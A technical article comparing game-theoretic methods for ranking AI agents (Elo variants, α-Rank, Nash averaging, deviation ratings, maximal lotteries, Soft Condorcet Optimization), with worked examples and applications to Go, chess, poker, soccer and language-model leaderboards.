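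The method splits the table of log-odds into two parts. The first is the differences between the agents' average log-odds, which is roughly what Elo measures, and the second is the cyclic remainder. In the four-agent game, A's average log-odds are 0.05 and B's are 1.05. The gap of −1.00 corresponds to a 27% chance that A beats B. Adding the remainder for this match-up, +1.20, gives +0.20, or 55%, which is the true win rate. For four agents, one extra pair of numbers per agent is enough to reproduce all six win rates exactly. Larger pools generally need more pairs, and the evaluator must choose how many.

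Balduzzi and colleagues tested the simplest version on seven variants of AlphaGo and the Go program Zen. They measured the overall gap between the predicted and actual win rates, which was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo. The three programs that form a cycle show the difference most clearly:

| Match-up | Actual win rate | Elo's forecast | mElo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network only vs AlphaGo with policy network only | 70% | 41% | 72% |
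| AlphaGo with policy network only vs Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| AlphaGo with value network only vs Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |

mElo picks the right favourite every time. A model with three numbers per agent should fit eight programs better than a model with one, so the size of the improvement is less informative than the corrected favourites.

mElo does not settle who is best. As Marris and Lanctot's team point out, it gives each agent a list of numbers, which doesn't amount to a ranking. Someone could rank the agents by r alone, but that discards the cycles again. Lanctot and colleagues add that copies of agents can distort mElo, as they do Elo.

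Bertrand and colleagues developed a more economical alternative that uses two numbers per agent, u and v:

log-odds of i beating j = uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ.

If every v is 1, this is ordinary Elo. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes the two numbers as skill and consistency. When every v is positive, the agent with the higher ratio u/v is the favourite, so the agents have a clear order, and higher values of v make the results more lopsided. When D leaves the four-agent pool, Elo wrongly puts B ahead of A. The two-number model can match all three remaining win rates and puts A first, since A narrowly beats everyone. With negative values of v, the model can also represent cycles, but Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are then harder to interpret as a ranking.

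### What each method is good for

Elo and its extensions are the only methods here that forecast matches. α-Rank scores of 0.2 for D and 0.1 for C don't show that C beats D in nine games out of ten, and the Nash averages of A, B and D are identical. Critics often say that Elo fails when there are cycles, but according to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, earlier work made this claim without proving it or defining failure precisely. Even in a cycle, Elo reproduces each agent's total number of wins, which is what many leaderboards are meant to measure.

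Nash averaging is bad at recovering a consensus order from limited data. In their 2026 comparison, Lanctot and colleagues generated results for eight agents on 50 tasks whose rankings were noisy versions of a single true ranking. They measured the average error in finding and ordering the top three agents over 10,000 samples, on a scale from 0 to 1. Elo's error was 0.009 and Nash averaging's was 0.124, because the equilibrium favours the hardest tasks, whose rankings can be far from the true one. The comparison didn't include α-Rank. Nash averaging is more useful when anyone can enter agents and evaluators must guard against padding, provided the game has two players and a winner.

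α-Rank is most useful for showing what stands between an agent and first place. In the four-agent game, its transition probabilities show that the populations leave A only for D. A developer who sees this knows which match-up to work on. Suppose the developer raises A's win rate against D from 45% to 55%. A then beats everyone, and its α-Rank score goes from 0.4 to 1. Its average win rate rises only from 0.517 to 0.550, so B still leads by a wide margin on average and in Elo.

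But α-Rank then gives B, C and D a score of 0 each. Nash averaging also ties them, at −0.05, since each wins 45% of its games against A. An evaluator has to go back to the averages or the payoff table to find out that B beats C and D 90% of the time.

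## What else can rank agents when more than two play or interests are mixed?

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and linear programming can find an equilibrium quickly. Nash averaging relies on both properties, but neither holds in general with more than two players or when both players can gain together.

Battle of the Sexes has three equilibria. If an evaluator rates player 1's options by their payoff against player 2's equilibrium strategy, each equilibrium gives a different order:

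| Equilibrium | Rating of the opera | Rating of the movies |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to the opera | 3 | 0 |
| Both go to the movies | 0 | 2 |
| Each picks their own favourite with probability 3/5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Finding even one Nash equilibrium can take too long. *Deviation Ratings* notes that no fast algorithm can approximate one as closely as desired in every game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The limiting logit equilibrium is one way to select an equilibrium, by starting from random play and following the equilibrium as players become more sensitive to payoffs. It gives a unique answer in almost every game, but solvers struggle when there are many players. In Battle of the Sexes, it selects the mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose different events 52% of the time.

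α-Rank avoids both problems, since solving linear equations gives its one set of scores for any finite α. But, as the stag hunt showed, its choice between stable profiles can depend on the kind of noise in the model.

### Letting players coordinate

Another way around the problem is to use correlated equilibrium, which is a looser definition than Nash equilibrium. Suppose a referee draws a profile at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which strategy to use. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player, once told their strategy, can gain on average by switching to another. In Battle of the Sexes, the referee can toss a coin to send both players to the opera or both to the movies. Each player then gets 2.5 on average, compared with 1.2 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

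In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to obey before they hear the instruction. Let σ(s) be the probability of profile s, Mₖ(s) player k's payoff there, and Mₖ(x, s₋ₖ) the payoff if player k uses x and the others keep their strategies. The condition is

sum over all profiles s of σ(s) × [Mₖ(x, s₋ₖ) − Mₖ(s)] ≤ 0

for every player k and every strategy x. For a correlated equilibrium, the inequality must also hold if one adds up only the profiles in which player k receives a particular instruction.

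In Rock-Paper-Scissors, suppose the referee always gives both players the same instruction, choosing each option a third of the time. Every game is a draw, and a player who instead commits to one option in advance also breaks even on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows the opponent was told the same and would switch to paper.

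Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both definitions, so solutions always exist. The conditions are linear in σ, which makes solutions much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. If every player learns by a method that leaves no regret, meaning that no single strategy used throughout would have done noticeably better, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This result holds in every game, unlike the match between α-Rank's groups and the outcomes of replicator dynamics, but it concerns only averages over time.

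### Payoff ratings

Marris and colleagues (2022) rate a strategy by its average payoff in the profiles where the referee assigns it. With the coin toss in Battle of the Sexes, player 1's rating is 3 for the opera and 2 for the movies. α-Rank scores each outcome 0.5, which shows only that the two are equally common.

Many distributions satisfy the conditions, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues replace the zero on the right of the inequality with a number ε and lower ε as far as they can. If ε is negative, every player loses by ignoring the referee. They then raise ε by a tiny amount and choose the distribution with the highest entropy. The small increase gives every profile some probability, which matters because an agent the referee never assigns has no rating. Without the increase, if one agent beats a second and both beat a third, the referee would assign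 only the best agent and leave the other two unrated.

These ratings assume that the players coordinate. In Chicken, the referee always sends one driver straight and tells the other to swerve, so going straight gets a rating of 1 and swerving gets −1. A plain average over the opponent's options ranks swerving first because it includes crashes. The plain average is the safer guide for two programs that share no signal.

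The method can handle games that have no natural two-player form. Marris and colleagues turned the 2018/19 Premier League season into a three-player game in which two players pick the home and away clubs and a third bets on which side will win. The ratings reflected home advantage, and two mid-table clubs, Leicester and Crystal Palace, received top ratings for their away results.

Copies of an agent get the same rating, but adding a copy can change the other agents' ratings because the highest-entropy distribution then spreads its probability over more profiles.

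### Deviation ratings

The 2025 method solves the problem of copies by rating each strategy according to the left side of the inequality, which is what a player would gain on average by always using that strategy instead of following the referee. In equilibrium this gain is never positive, so the best possible rating is zero.

The algorithm looks for the strictest equilibrium, the one in which ignoring the referee costs the most:

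1. A linear program finds the distribution that makes the largest gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. The strategies that cannot go below this value receive it as their rating, and the algorithm freezes them.
3. The program runs again on the remaining strategies, with the frozen gains held in place, until every strategy has a rating.

At least one strategy freezes in each round, so the number of rounds is at most the total number of strategies.

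In Battle of the Sexes, suppose the referee sends both players to the opera with probability q and otherwise to the movies. Player 1 loses 2(1 − q) on average by always choosing the opera and 3q by always choosing the movies. Player 2 loses 3(1 − q) and 2q for the same choices. The smallest of these four losses is largest at q = ½, where it equals 1, and any chance of a mismatch would reduce this minimum. Each player's favourite is therefore rated −1. The distribution is now fixed, so the second round rates each player's other option −1.5.

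If player 1 gets a second, identical opera option, the referee can split the opera instructions between the two versions in many ways, but no split changes what anyone would gain by disobeying. The possible sets of gains are therefore the same as before. Because the algorithm chooses among gains, not distributions, all the old ratings stay the same and the copy is rated −1.

Marris and colleagues prove this clone invariance for any number of players and any payoffs. They also prove that the ratings always exist and are unique, since the smallest possible value of the largest gain is unique even when several distributions reach it. If one strategy never does worse than another, whatever the other players choose, each term in its sum is at least as large, so its rating is at least as high. Like α-Rank's scores, the ratings don't change if a player receives a bonus that depends only on what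 the others do. An agent that chooses at random between existing agents gets the average of their ratings, weighted by how often it chooses each.

In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings are Nash averages shifted by a constant. In the four-agent game the constant is zero, so the two methods give the same ratings.

Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the winning margins differ and both players lose 8 if they choose the same option. Plain averages rank rock first, while deviation ratings tie all three at −0.028. When the pool was filled with agents that mostly play paper, the averages favoured scissors instead, but the deviation ratings still tied every agent.

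They also applied the method to language models, using LiveBench benchmark results on 18 tasks as of August 2024. Two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player's payoff is their model's score on the task minus the other model's score, and the task player's payoff is the absolute difference between the scores. The task player therefore prefers tasks that separate the models, whereas in Nash averaging's agent-versus-task game, the task player prefers the hardest tasks.

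Elo and plain averages gave nearly identical ratings, while deviation ratings produced a four-way tie for first place between GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had a different strength. For example, Claude did well at writing code, Gemini at summarising and GPT-4o at a word-grouping puzzle. The tie helps someone who can use a different model for each job, but not someone who must pick one.

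### Games as voters

Voting methods can rank agents without the full payoff table, which may be far too large to fill in for a game with seven players. In Voting-as-Evaluation, Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or match as a voter whose ballot ranks the agents by how well they did. A voting rule then combines the ballots. Scores on different tasks need not be comparable, because only the order within each task counts. Evaluators can also give more weight to the tasks they care about.

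Their introductory example is a pentathlon with three athletes, in which each event counts as a ballot. One event ranks them A, B, C, one ranks them A, C, B, two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three. This makes C the Condorcet winner, the agent that beats each of the others on a majority of ballots. Elo ties A and C, since each wins six of its ten pairwise comparisons.

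All nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried on 54 Atari games put the program Rainbow first among eight agents, although no two games ranked the agents in the same order. Adding human and random players had changed Nash averaging's winners, but it left the voting rules' order of the original eight almost unchanged.

Ballots omit some of the information α-Rank uses. They don't record margins, and because they compare players within a match, they can't show that everyone did well. In the stag hunt, every match between a hare hunter and a stag hunter counts as a vote for hare hunting, and no ballot records the payoff of 4 that two stag hunters earn together. Voting therefore ranks hare hunting first, as one-population α-Rank does.

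### Maximal lotteries

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner because the majorities form a cycle. A maximal lottery deals with this by giving each agent a probability of being the winner. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. For each pair of agents, the evaluator computes the margin

(ballots that prefer i to j − ballots that prefer j to i) / (ballots that compare i and j).

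These margins are the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game, and the maximal lottery is its equilibrium mixture, so no agent beats it on average. The original game can have any number of players and any payoffs, but the margin game is always two-player and zero-sum, which makes its equilibria easy to find.

In the four-agent game, if each match counts as a ballot, the maximal lottery is the same mixture that Nash averaging gives, so exact copies again share the original's probability. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability. The method is population-consistent, meaning that if two groups of voters have the same maximal lottery, so does the combined group. Lanctot and colleagues point out that no deterministic voting rule can both have this property and always elect a Condorcet winner.

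Removing the winners, solving the game again for the remaining agents and repeating gives a full ranking. On AgentBench, this produced 17 levels from 25 models. Each of the top six levels had a single winner, starting with GPT-4. ChatGLM and text-bison-001 then shared a level with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.43. Text-davinci-002 was alone on a higher level, although its overall benchmark score differed from text-bison-001's by only 0.07.

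A maximal lottery can change sharply with the mix of voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two language groups. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. Within each group, every win is by 80% to 20%. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both others overall and gets all the probability. If they cast 49%, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and model 2 gets the remaining 1%.

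Their alternative, the robust lottery, maximises the worst result over all plausible mixes of voters and all opponents. In this example it picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third. This mix wins at least 40% of comparisons against any model in either group, while model 1 alone wins only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Khalaf and colleagues also divided votes by prompt language on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. There the maximal lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, while the robust lottery mixed it with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 and had a better result in its worst language group.

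### Soft Condorcet Optimization

An evaluator who wants a single order can use the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results on the ballots. Suppose each pair in the four-agent game plays 100 matches. The order A, B, C, D contradicts 175 results, and Elo's order B, A, C, D contradicts 185. α-Rank's large-α order A, B, D, C contradicts 255, because it puts D above C even though C wins 90 of their 100 matches. Kemeny–Young chooses A, B, C, D, which goes against the majority result in only one pair, where D has a narrow advantage over A.

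Checking every ranking becomes impossible as the pool grows, since 16 agents have about 21 trillion. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replace the count with a smooth approximation. Each agent a gets a rating θₐ between fixed limits. Whenever a ballot places a above b, the ratings incur a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ)).

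The penalty is close to 0 if a's rating is well above b's and close to 1 if it is well below. The parameter τ sets how gradual the transition between them is. The sum of the penalties approximates the number of disagreements, and the computer lowers this sum step by step by adjusting the ratings. It can do this after every match, as with Elo.

The method differs from Elo by capping each penalty at 1. Suppose two ballots rank the agents A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner, but A wins seven of the 15 comparisons and C wins six, so Elo puts A first. In the usual Elo fit, the penalty for a wrong forecast keeps growing with the rating gap, so C's two last places pull its rating down heavily. With the capped penalty, C ranks first because it beats each of the others on a majority of ballots.

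Lanctot and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, minimizing the total penalty always gives it the highest allowed rating. For a Condorcet winner c and any other agent b, the two penalties combine into a constant plus c's margin of victory times a term that shrinks as c's rating rises, so raising c's rating always lowers the total penalty.

The method may not find the lowest total, because the search can get stuck at a local minimum. On 12,680 sets of ballots from elections, sports and other sources, it put the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time in every size group up to 500 alternatives, but only 56% of the time above 500. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, three rankings tie for the fewest disagreements and the choice among them is arbitrary, so a user who sees only the ratings might mistake the order for a real difference in strength.

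The main advantage of Soft Condorcet Optimization is that it works with sparse data. Lanctot and colleagues tested it on the board game Diplomacy, where seven players negotiate and form alliances. The data covered 31,049 matches among 52,958 people, so a payoff table would need more than 10³² entries. They fitted a ranking to most of the matches and used it to predict the finishing order in 3,000 others. On average, Soft Condorcet Optimization got 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each match wrong, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and the best earlier voting rule. Guessing would get 10.5 wrong, so no method predicted these matches well.

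Soft Condorcet Optimization, a voting-based method, beat Elo on Atari data in the 2026 comparison by Lanctot and colleagues, with an average error of 0.019 against 0.033 for the top three agents. The Atari data had no independently known true ranking, so they measured error against the ranking with the fewest disagreements, which is what Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to find. On artificial data with a known true ranking, Elo had the lower error, 0.009 against 0.012. Li and colleagues use α-Rank within each game and Soft Condorcet Optimization across games.

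### Equilibria without numerical payoffs

α-Rank with infinite α needs to know only which options each player prefers, given what the others do. Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, define a Nash equilibrium for the same kind of information. The difficulty is that a player facing a randomised opponent normally compares average payoffs, and rankings have no averages.

One method picks a player's best reply by a vote. Suppose an opponent plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. Each of the opponent's choices becomes a ballot with that weight, ranking the player's own options from best to worst against it. The ballot for rock, for example, ranks paper first, then rock, then scissors. The Borda rule gives two points for first place and one for second, so rock scores 1.15, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.80, and rock is the best reply. In an equilibrium, every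 player uses only options that win this vote.

Gemp and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists for several families of voting rules, including Borda and maximal lotteries. Ordinary Nash equilibrium is the special case in which ballots award points equal to payoffs. A game can still have several equilibria, and no fast method finds one in general. Even a strictly competitive game can stop being zero-sum when Borda points replace the payoffs.

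One test of the idea used Atari results, with one player choosing an agent and the other choosing a game. Each agent received one of four grades in each game instead of a score. Rainbow ranked first even though an opponent chose the games, whereas Nash averaging on rescaled scores had put it in a four-way tie.

### A different winner for each task

All these methods give one result for the whole pool, but the best model for a mathematics question may not be the best for a poem. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt or user group. The payoffs are the margins of a maximal lottery, restricted to that context. A small penalty on concentrated mixtures makes the equilibrium unique.

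In practice, each prompt has feedback on only a few models. NashEval estimates the missing comparisons, corrects for errors in those estimates, and trains a model to predict the equilibrium from the context, so it doesn't have to solve a new game for each one.

Ma and colleagues measure the margin by which an opponent who knows the chosen mixture could win, where 0 means the mixture is unbeatable and 1 means it always loses. With ten language models and 8,742 prompts, NashEval scored 0.380, a maximal lottery for the whole pool 0.423, and the best Bradley–Terry model that adapts to the prompt 0.395. In a driving simulation with five agents, the scores were 0.066, 0.105 and 0.099, respectively. The improvement on language models is small, and a mixture that scores 0.380 would still lose 69% to 31% against such an opponent if there were no ties. In simulations with a single judge, whose preferences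 formed no cycles, NashEval did about as well as Bradley–Terry. It did better only with three or more judges, whose combined preferences could form cycles.

### The methods compared

| Method | Players | Payoffs | Unique result? | Effect of exact copies | Cycles | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-Rank | Any number | Any | Yes, for finite α | Can change the order | Members share the time, often unequally | Linear equations with one unknown per profile |
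| Nash averaging | Two | Zero-sum | Yes, with highest entropy | None on ratings | Top cycle ties | Fast optimisation over agents |
| Payoff ratings (2022) | Any number | Any | Yes, with highest entropy | Can change other ratings | Members usually tie | Optimisation over all profiles |
| Deviation ratings | Any number | Any | Yes | None on ratings | Members usually tie | At most one linear program per strategy, each over all profiles |
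| Maximal lotteries | Any number, reduced to pairs | Order of finish | Not always | Copies share the original's probability | Members share the probability | One linear program over pairs |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | Any number, reduced to pairs | Order of finish | Not always | No guarantee | Forced into an order | Repeated small updates, practical for tens of thousands of agents |
| Equilibria over rankings | Any number | Each player's ranking of their own options | Not always | Depends on the voting rule | Usually a mixture | No fast method in general |
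| NashEval | Any number, reduced to pairs | Preferences in each context | Yes, because of the penalty | Can shift the mixture | Usually a mixture | Training a model, then one prediction per context |

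## What has the method shown when applied to real agents?

In the studies of real agents that allow a comparison with a simpler score, α-Rank puts the same agent first, sometimes tied with one other. This contrasts with the invented four-agent game, where different ranking methods put different agents first. With real agents, the differences appear in the lower ranks, and some of them depend on a single match-up.

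### The 2019 experiments

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested α-Rank on five games. They used a single population for games in which the two sides are interchangeable, and a separate population for each player in poker.

| Game | Players | Agents | States ranked | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (AlphaGo variants) | 2 | 7 | 7 agents | 1.0 |
| Chess (AlphaZero snapshots) | 2 | 56 | 56 agents | 0.39 |
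| Simulated soccer | 2 teams | 10 | 10 agents | 0.42 |
| Kuhn poker | 3 | 4 per player | 64 profiles | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 4 | 4 per player | 256 profiles | 0.08 |
| Leduc poker | 2 | 3 per player | 9 profiles | 1.0 |

The seven AlphaGo variants use all the combinations of three components: a policy network that suggests moves, a value network that estimates who is winning, and rollouts, which quickly play a position out to the end. The program with all three beat the other six, so with a large α it scores 1 and they score 0.

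This result only confirms the win rates, which already show that the full program wins every match-up, and it does not rank the other six agents, which all tie at 0. The method did save the analyst work. The earlier study by Tuyls and colleagues drew diagrams of three agents at a time, and covering every group of three takes 35 diagrams for seven agents and would take 27,720 for the 56 chess agents.

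The result was similarly clear in Leduc poker, a small poker game with a six-card deck. The three agents for each player came from successive stages of a training method in which each new agent learns to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. The evolutionary process spent all its time in the profile where both players use agent 0. Tuyls and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with replicator dynamics, but they had to choose between equilibria by hand, whereas α-Rank made the choice automatically.

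### Chess: which snapshots beat which?

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. They saved 56 copies of its network during training and treated each copy as an agent. The last copy, saved after 99.4% of the training, ranked first with a score of 0.39. The copy from 86.4% ranked fifth with 0.05, ahead of the copies from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%.

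We can work out which snapshots beat which from their scores. When α is large, an agent's score times the number of agents that beat it equals the total score of the agents it beats. The last snapshot scores 0.39, so the others total 0.61. If two snapshots beat it, the ones it beats would have to total 0.78, which is impossible. So exactly one snapshot beats it, and the ones it beats total 0.39. The snapshot that beats it must therefore score 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22, which is the score of the 93.9% snapshot.

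Applying the same reasoning to the other five leaves only one possible set of results. This assumes that α was large enough, there were no ties, and only these six snapshots belong to the group that populations never leave.

| Snapshot | α-Rank score | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 | 98.7%, 94.7%, 88.8%, 86.4% | 93.9% |
| 93.9% | 0.22 | 99.4%, 88.8%, 86.4% | 98.7%, 94.7% |
| 98.7% | 0.19 | 94.7%, 93.9%, 88.8% | 99.4%, 86.4% |
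| 94.7% | 0.14 | 93.9%, 88.8%, 86.4% | 99.4%, 98.7% |
| 86.4% | 0.05 | 98.7% | 99.4%, 94.7%, 93.9%, 88.8% |
| 88.8% | 0.01 | 86.4% | 99.4%, 98.7%, 94.7%, 93.9% |

These results give shares of 33, 19, 16, 12, 4 and 1 out of 85, which round to all six published scores.

The 86.4% snapshot holds its rank only because it beat the 98.7% snapshot. It loses to the 88.8% snapshot, which ranks below it. If the 98.7% snapshot had beaten the 86.4% snapshot instead, the 86.4% and 88.8% snapshots would both score 0, and the 98.7% snapshot would move up from third to second with a score of 0.30. Late snapshots of one training run may be close in strength, so a small sampling error could have produced such a change.

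Each of the six must also beat the 50 snapshots outside the group, because otherwise populations could leave it. The last snapshot therefore beats 54 opponents, the next three beat 53 each, and the other two beat 51 each. Ranking by these counts gives the same order as α-Rank, which also breaks the ties.

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared the scores with the Nash equilibrium mixture that had the highest entropy. They repeated the comparison throughout training, using only the snapshots saved up to each point. Both methods favoured the latest snapshots, and older ones sometimes dropped out and came back later. The two methods ranked some agents differently, but both showed that AlphaZero generally became stronger with training.

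### Soccer: a change in the order

In the soccer game, two simulated players on each side control their bodies in a physics engine. The ten agents differ in their learning algorithm or network design. The researchers who built the game had singled out agents A, B and C as the strongest. α-Rank also ranked these three highest, but it gave positive scores to G, J and F as well. The other four scored 0.

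The same calculation again leaves only one possible set of results among the six:

| Agent | α-Rank score | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.42 | A, G, J, F | B |
| A | 0.17 | B, G, F | C, J |
| B | 0.16 | C, J | A, G, F |
| G | 0.14 | B, J, F | C, A |
| J | 0.07 | A, F | C, B, G |
| F | 0.04 | B | C, A, G, J |

Here α-Rank's ordering differs from a simple count of wins. G beats three of the other five agents, including B, while B beats two. But B ranks higher because it is the only agent that beats C, where the populations spend 42% of their time. D ranks above C in the four-agent game for the same reason. B's third place is therefore a poor measure of its results against the whole pool.

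### Poker with three and four players

In Kuhn poker, each player starts with two chips, puts one in the pot and receives one card. The agents came from successive rounds of fictitious play. Agent 0 plays at random, and each later agent is approximately the best reply to an even mixture of the earlier ones.

The profile in which everyone uses agent 3, which one might expect to rank first, came second with three players and fifth with four. In the four-player game, the top profile was (3, 3, 3, 2). Its score of 0.08 is low, but it is 20 times what the profile would get if the populations spent equal time in all 256 profiles.

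The twelve highest-scoring profiles account for 0.60 of the time. Adding up their scores by player and agent gives:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Player 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Agent 3 is clearly ahead for players 2 and 3. For player 4, it comes last of the three, and agent 1, which trained only against random opponents, is slightly ahead of agent 2. The other 244 profiles together account for 0.40 of the time, so including them could change the order for players 1 and 4.

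α-Rank adds more in this game than it does for AlphaGo, because this pattern would be hard to find in a table of 256 rows with four payoffs each. Averaging each agent's winnings in each seat over all line-ups might also reveal it, although this simpler method would give random opponents as much weight as trained ones. Omidshafiei and colleagues do not compare the two methods.

### Which agents work well together?

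Koliou and Vouros used a graph-colouring puzzle in which two agents simultaneously colour the blocks of a small map as the game gradually reveals it. The agents lose points if neighbouring blocks have the same colour, and lose a point if they both choose the same block. The researchers trained 11 agents with different styles, such as a preference for warm colours or for blocks with many neighbours, and ran 5,000 games for every pairing.

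The top profile had a score of 0.42 at α = 2, which rose to 1 at higher values of α. In this profile, player 1 uses a style called WL and prefers warm colours and blocks with few neighbours. Player 2 uses CA and prefers cool colours and blocks with many neighbours. These styles fit together well because the players rarely compete for a colour or a block.

α-Rank's top-ranked pair, WL and CA, is a Nash equilibrium in Koliou and Vouros's payoff table. No style earns more against CA than WL's 3.17, and none earns more against WL than CA's 3.22. The pair's total of 6.39 is also the joint highest in the table. Koliou and Vouros present the ranking as a disagreement with Nash equilibrium because they say that the only equilibria pair WL with L, a style that prefers blocks with few neighbours and has no colour preference. But L earns 3.15 against WL, and a player who switched from L to CA would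 earn 3.22, so that pair is not an equilibrium.

The first place itself is fragile. All 242 payoffs in the table lie between 3.06 and 3.24, so the ranking depends on very small differences. The two players have the same role, so a style should earn about the same against CA whether it is player 1 or player 2. The table gives these payoffs for the three best partners:

| Style paired with CA | Payoff as player 1 | Payoff as player 2 | Average |
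|---|---|---|---|
| WL | 3.17 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| W (warm colours) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| M (few colours) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

WL leads by 0.01 in one seat and trails by 0.01 in the other. If the payoffs were averaged over the two seats, they would be equal, and the populations would drift between the three partners instead of settling on WL. In the published ranking, the profile with WL as player 1 and CA as player 2 scores 0.42, but the profile with the seats swapped is not in the top six.

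The winner also changed when Koliou and Vouros used other maps. On a second map, a cool-colour and a warm-colour style came first with 0.18, and on a third, W and CA came first with 0.34. When they averaged the payoffs from all three maps, M and CA came first with 0.31, and the original winner came sixth with 0.03. CA's presence in most of the top pairs is a more reliable finding than which pair came first. CA also has the highest average payoff on the first map, in either seat.

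### Language-model agents

*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) compares α-Rank with two simpler scores on the same results. The agents used either Qwen3, run locally, or OpenAI's o4-mini. They took on seven roles, such as economist or indigenous rights advocate, and discussed nine questions about carbon markets for five rounds each. Depending on the version, an agent could keep notes, search the web, or rewrite parts of its own instructions after reflecting on the discussion.

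Afterwards, the agents answered a common set of questions, and GPT-4.1 judged their answers in pairs. Each tournament had at least 800 comparisons. People also judged a sample of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-4.1 80% of the time.

The table shows Elo ratings, α-Rank scores and abilities from the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for draws. An ability of 1 is average. Agents not in the table scored 0 in α-Rank.

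| Tournament | Agent | Elo | Ability | α-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Notes, rewriting, web | 1316 | 1.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 | Notes, rewriting | 1294 | 1.43 | 0.50 |
| o4-mini | Notes, rewriting, web | 1278 | 1.38 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | Notes, rewriting | 1234 | 1.26 | 0.26 |
| o4-mini | Notes, web | 1204 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| o4-mini | Notes | 1170 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Both models | o4-mini: notes, rewriting, web | 1451 | 2.84 | 0.50 |
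| Both models | o4-mini: notes | 1376 | 1.84 | 0.50 |

The study concludes that agents improve when they rewrite their instructions. For Qwen3, all three methods support this conclusion. The two agents that could rewrite their instructions are far ahead of the others, which have Elo ratings of 1143 or lower.

For o4-mini, α-Rank makes the conclusion look weaker. The agent that could only keep notes scores 0.25, almost the same as the agent that could also rewrite its instructions. Their Elo ratings are 64 points apart, which implies that the rewriting agent wins 59% of the time. In the tournament with both models, the note-taking agent ties for first place.

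The methods also disagree about the o4-mini agent with notes and web search. Elo ranks it above the agent with notes alone, while the other two methods rank it below. Elo is the least reliable of the three here, because the study updated the ratings after every comparison instead of fitting them to all the results at once. The abilities, which do come from such a fit, imply a nearly even match between the two agents. Despite this small difference, α-Rank gives the agent with notes alone a score of 0.25 and the agent with notes and web search a score of 0.02.

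The ties for first place are also odd, because the abilities imply that the top agent should win 55% of its decided comparisons with the runner-up in the Qwen3 tournament and 61% in the tournament with both models. In ordinary α-Rank with a large α, either advantage would be enough that the population would spend no time on the runner-up.

The ties may have occurred because the runner-up won exactly half of the comparisons between the two agents. They could also come from the study's variant of α-Rank, in which each player can face a copy of its own agent. If the payoff table has a zero for those match-ups, the process cycles through four profiles forever, and each agent gets exactly half of the time, however one-sided their record is. The ties are therefore weak evidence that the two agents are equally good, although the study interprets them as joint dominance.

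### Sixteen algorithms and hundreds of games

The largest application is the September 2026 study by Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They had a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, write and improve programs for Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses moves by simulating many continuations of a game. They ran this process five times and compared the best program from each run with the same 15 established search algorithms.

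The researchers ranked the 16 algorithms within each game by infinite-α α-Rank, then combined the rankings with Soft Condorcet Optimization, counting each game's ranking as one ballot.

A ballot must rank all 16 algorithms, but in the exact limit of large α, every algorithm outside the leading group scores 0. The small amount of noise, ε, in the infinite-α version separates these scores. For example, in the version of the four-agent game in which A beats everyone, B, C and D score about 0.019, 0.007 and 0.003 with ε = 0.01 and one population, and this order matches their head-to-head results.

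With 50 milliseconds per move, the ratings were:

| Games | New algorithms, average of five runs | Best established algorithm | Games in which the new algorithm outranks PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 used to develop the algorithms | 509.3 | 506.8 (RPO) | 65% |
| 19 human-designed games held back for testing | 509.4 | 506.6 (RPO) | 62% |
| 360 that a language model programmed from written rules | 509.0 | 506.9 (SA-MCTS-4P) | 70% |
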